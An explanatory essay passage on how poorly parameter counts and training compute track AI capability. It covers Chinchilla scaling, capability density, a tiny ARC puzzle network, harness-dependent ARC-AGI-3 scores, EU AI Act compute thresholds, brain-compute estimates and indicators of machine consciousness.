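A weight is like a synapse in that it sets how strongly one unit affects another, but the likeness is limited. A synapse keeps changing as the animal learns, while engineers usually freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. A synapse connects only two neurons, while a language model applies the same weights to every token it reads, though many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Parameter counts also can't be converted to neuron counts at a fixed rate, since imitating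 one simulated neuron took anywhere from 8,000 to 10 million parameters, depending on the imitating model.

### Chinchilla and Gopher

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Their team at the AI company DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

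L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited training text.

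In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the data from a graph in the original paper and found that the published coefficients fitted it poorly, because the original team's fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366, where L is loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. If N grows tenfold and D stays the same, the second term shrinks by more than half and the other two don't change. For models of one design with the same training text, size therefore predicts loss very well, though increasing it brings diminishing returns.

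Model size appears in only one of the formula's terms, however, so a model can be too large for the amount of text it is trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that this was true of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text. The loss figures in the table come from the corrected formula. MMLU is a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects.

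| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6*ND*) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Loss due to limited parameters | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss due to limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla's smaller size raised its predicted loss by 0.031, but its extra training text lowered it by 0.057. By the same formula, a model trained on only 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters to match it, some 31 times as many as Chinchilla has. That estimate is rough because the formula comes from much smaller models. The two real models also differed in more than size and amount of text. By the 6*ND* rule, Chinchilla used about 17% more compute, and it had a better training algorithm and a slightly different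 way of dividing text into tokens. Still, Chinchilla also beat a model with 530 billion parameters on most of the tests given to both, so ranking the models of 2022 by parameter count would have put them in badly the wrong order.

The corrected formula implies a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter at this scale, the same ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla. A later check of the same graph, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), also supports their main finding that parameters and text should grow together. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. A company that expects many users may prefer to train a small model for much longer, because a small model is cheaper to run. Two models with the same number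 of parameters can therefore differ greatly in training compute.

### When the training recipe changes

Training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so it should be the better predictor of capability, and within a family of similar models it is a good one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They express a model's score on this scale as *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training compute, *k* is the gain from extra compute, and *b* measures how good its design and training methods are. Their average estimate of *k* is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score.

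Among the best models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given level therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The true factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, because Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate *k* for only three families of four models each, all made by the same company. If the factor is near six, comparing two models by compute can be off by a factor of 36 when one is two years older.

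OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 illustrate the problem. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 2.09 on their scale and GPT-5, in its high-effort setting, at 2.65. With unchanged methods, that gain would take about 28 times the compute at the average value of *k*, or 16 to 106 times at the values for the separate families. But *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that GPT-5 very likely used less compute. The compute numbers are Epoch AI's estimates, not figures from OpenAI.

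Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how OpenAI trained the model. Developers first pre-train a model on a lot of text, then post-train it, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. They used to spend about 100 times as much compute on the first stage as on the second. New methods of post-training for reasoning made the second stage far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training could match the results of spending $200 million and $2 million under the old methods, a saving of about 89%. The larger model, GPT-4.5, may also have disappointed OpenAI. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an Epoch AI analyst says he believes the company thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

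Training compute is also hard to define. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total once OpenAI's experiments are included. If a large model writes training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's training belongs in the small model's total. Training compute leaves out the extra compute a reasoning model uses each time it answers. Some of GPT-5's lead in its high-effort setting comes from thinking for longer.

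### Facts need room, reasoning needs less

Newer models also need fewer parameters to perform equally well. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. From 29 models and five tests, they calculated that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is about a twelvefold increase per year. They cite a model with 2.4 billion parameters that matched a 7-billion-parameter model released four months earlier.

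That example comes from a series of models that the team itself released, according to Tsinghua University. Some team members also work for an AI company, so they have an interest in small models looking good. A more basic problem is that Xiao and colleagues' definition assumes a reference model trained on one trillion tokens, so a model trained on more will seem denser even if its design is no better. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on ten trillion tokens would have an effective size of about 17 billion parameters. Some of the rise in density may therefore be due to longer training.

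The trend also seems to fail for factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 models could recall. The logarithm of a model's parameter count explained 81.5% of the variation in scores, whereas brain volume explains 4 to 8% of the variation in IQ in people. The densing law predicts that scores at a given model size should rise by about 15 percentage points a year, but the measured gain was under two points and consistent with zero.

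This is what the earlier arithmetic about synapses and vocabulary suggests. Storing more facts takes more parameters, but better methods can greatly improve reasoning without adding any. Parameter count is therefore a strong proxy for stored knowledge and a much weaker one for reasoning. The same could be true of brains, although nobody has a comparable test of how much a bee or a crow knows.

### Seven million parameters and a set of puzzles

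*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a network with 7 million parameters, about a seventh of the number of synapses in a fruit fly's brain. It did well on ARC-AGI puzzles that many large models failed to solve. In each puzzle, the solver sees two or three examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another, then has to apply the same change to a new grid.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) |
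|---|---|---|---|
| Jolicoeur-Martineau's network | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not public | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion, as she lists it | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The network has only two layers but uses them repeatedly. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. In each cycle it revises the notes six times and then the answer once. It runs three cycles per round, for up to 16 rounds. An answer can therefore pass through 3 × 7 × 2 × 16 = 672 layers of processing, all of which use the same few million parameters. A parameter count doesn't measure how often a network uses each parameter, just as a neuron count doesn't measure how long an animal spends working on a problem.

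The small network is also very specialised. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it separately for each type of puzzle and made up to 1,000 altered copies of each ARC puzzle, for example by rotating the grids or swapping colours. A version for Sudoku solved 87.4% of very hard problems, but the same design solved none of the mazes. Unlike DeepSeek R1, the small network cannot write an essay or a computer program, so it is closer to the four-neuron circuit that counts shapes than to a small general intelligence.

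The figure of 7 million excludes the separate code that the network learns for each altered copy of each puzzle. If each code has 512 numbers, the same as the network's width, then 800 puzzles with 1,000 copies each need about 410 million numbers. Training sets these numbers, so they are parameters by the usual definition, although the network uses only a tiny share of them for any one puzzle.

More parameters did not always help. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the layers and halved the repetitions, the score on Sudoku fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. With only 1,000 original problems to learn from, the larger network probably memorised more and generalised less. But the best large model in her comparison, Grok 4, beat the small network on both sets of puzzles, and a custom system based on Grok 4 scored higher still, at 79.6% and 29.4%.

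### One model with two scores

A model's score can change a great deal without any change to the model. ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. A model plays them through a harness, which is software that shows it each state of the game and passes on its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, gives two scores for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026: 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

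With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only its own written notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets long. The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, but the gap remains when the setting is the same.

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
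|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra had the same parameters and training in every row. Comparing scores from different harnesses can be very misleading, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that Sol, too, did far better with a different harness.

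Comparisons of animals have a similar problem. Eight cats ranked with the apes or below the wolf, depending on the width of the tube used to test them. Which harness is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it tests them all under the same conditions. The other harness is better for finding out what Astra can do at its best, since a person who forgot most of their reasoning after every move would also play badly. Part of the ability then belongs to the model and its software together, much as a bee counts partly through its scanning flight.

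### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 nevertheless uses a compute count as a legal threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Training Chinchilla took about a seventeenth of that compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model would cross the threshold at about 290 billion parameters, but a model with 70 billion parameters would also cross it after training on 24 trillion tokens.

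Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Later evidence mostly supports her. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train now could be matched next year by one that takes 1.7 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the capabilities of the best models are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in models that run on a personal computer. A small model trained only on biological data could also be dangerous in that field while staying far below the threshold.

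Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute is also easy to calculate and harder to manipulate than a test score. They think regulators should use it to decide which models to examine more closely, then test those models' capabilities directly to decide what the developers must do.

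The Act largely follows this approach. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even if it crosses the compute threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of users and its test results. The threshold determines which providers must notify the Commission, but crossing it is only rebuttable evidence of what a model can do. Hooker's objection is strongest against a threshold that is never revised, and the Act gives the Commission power to change this one.

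### The brain in operations per second

If parameters don't correspond to synapses, perhaps one can compare brains and computers by how much computing they do. Joseph Carlsmith tried this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the research funder Open Philanthropy. One of his methods is to count signals at synapses:

1. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
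2. A neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals reach synapses each second.
3. Reproducing the effect of one signal might take between 1 and 100 FLOP.
4. Matching the brain would therefore take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, and unlikely that the task would take more than 10²¹. The third step is the hardest to check, for the same reasons that single neurons are hard to compare with artificial units. 100 FLOP may be far too few if the details of dendrites matter, or more than enough if most of them don't.

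These figures are for running a brain, not training one. Multiplying them by the billion or so seconds in the first 30 years of life gives a total to compare with training compute, between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP is 59 times the low end of that range and less than 1% of the high end. The EU's threshold also falls inside the range. Thirty years may also be the wrong period, since much of the structure of a baby's brain comes from evolution.

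The same method gives a fruit fly, with its 50 million synapses, between 5 million and 5 billion FLOP per second. A phone's graphics chip can do about a trillion, at least 200 times as many, but that capacity alone doesn't make a phone behave like a fly. Carlsmith distinguished having enough computing power from knowing what to do with it. His estimates suggest what hardware might be sufficient with the right program, so they can't show that a machine with the estimated amount of compute has a person's abilities.

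### Looking for indicators of consciousness

A large model that writes fluently about its feelings is likely to make some people think it has a mind. Its words are poor evidence, because it learned to write from people who described theirs. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues therefore proposed in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that investigators should look at how a system works inside. They took several scientific theories of consciousness, global workspace theory among them, and derived 14 indicator properties. For example, they ask whether a system:

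- feeds the results of its processing back in as input
- has several specialised parts that share a workspace of limited capacity
- monitors how reliable its own perceptions are
- learns from feedback to pursue goals, and balances them when they conflict

None of the 14 indicators is a number of parameters or an amount of compute. Butlin, Long and colleagues concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. In *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), they and others again treat the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower confidence that a system is conscious, not as a test it must pass.

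Jolicoeur-Martineau's tiny network arguably has the first property in the list, because it repeatedly feeds its notes and draft answer back into the same two layers. A standard language model with a thousand times as many parameters passes each token through its layers in one direction, and feeds back only the tokens it has written. The smaller system therefore does better on this indicator, though a single indicator is weak evidence and hardly anyone would conclude from it that the network is conscious.

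The approach depends on the stated assumption that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends instead on the physical connections of the hardware, so an ordinary computer would have very little of it whatever program it ran. If that theory is correct, no parameter count would be high enough. If the assumption about computation is correct, a large model could still lack the right organisation, while a small one might have it.

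Parameter counts also raise a difficulty that neuron counts do not. A company can run the same model in thousands of conversations at once, and its parameter count stays the same however many copies are running. Anyone who used parameter counts as moral weights, as some people use neuron counts, would first have to decide whether the weight belongs to the stored model, each running copy or each conversation.
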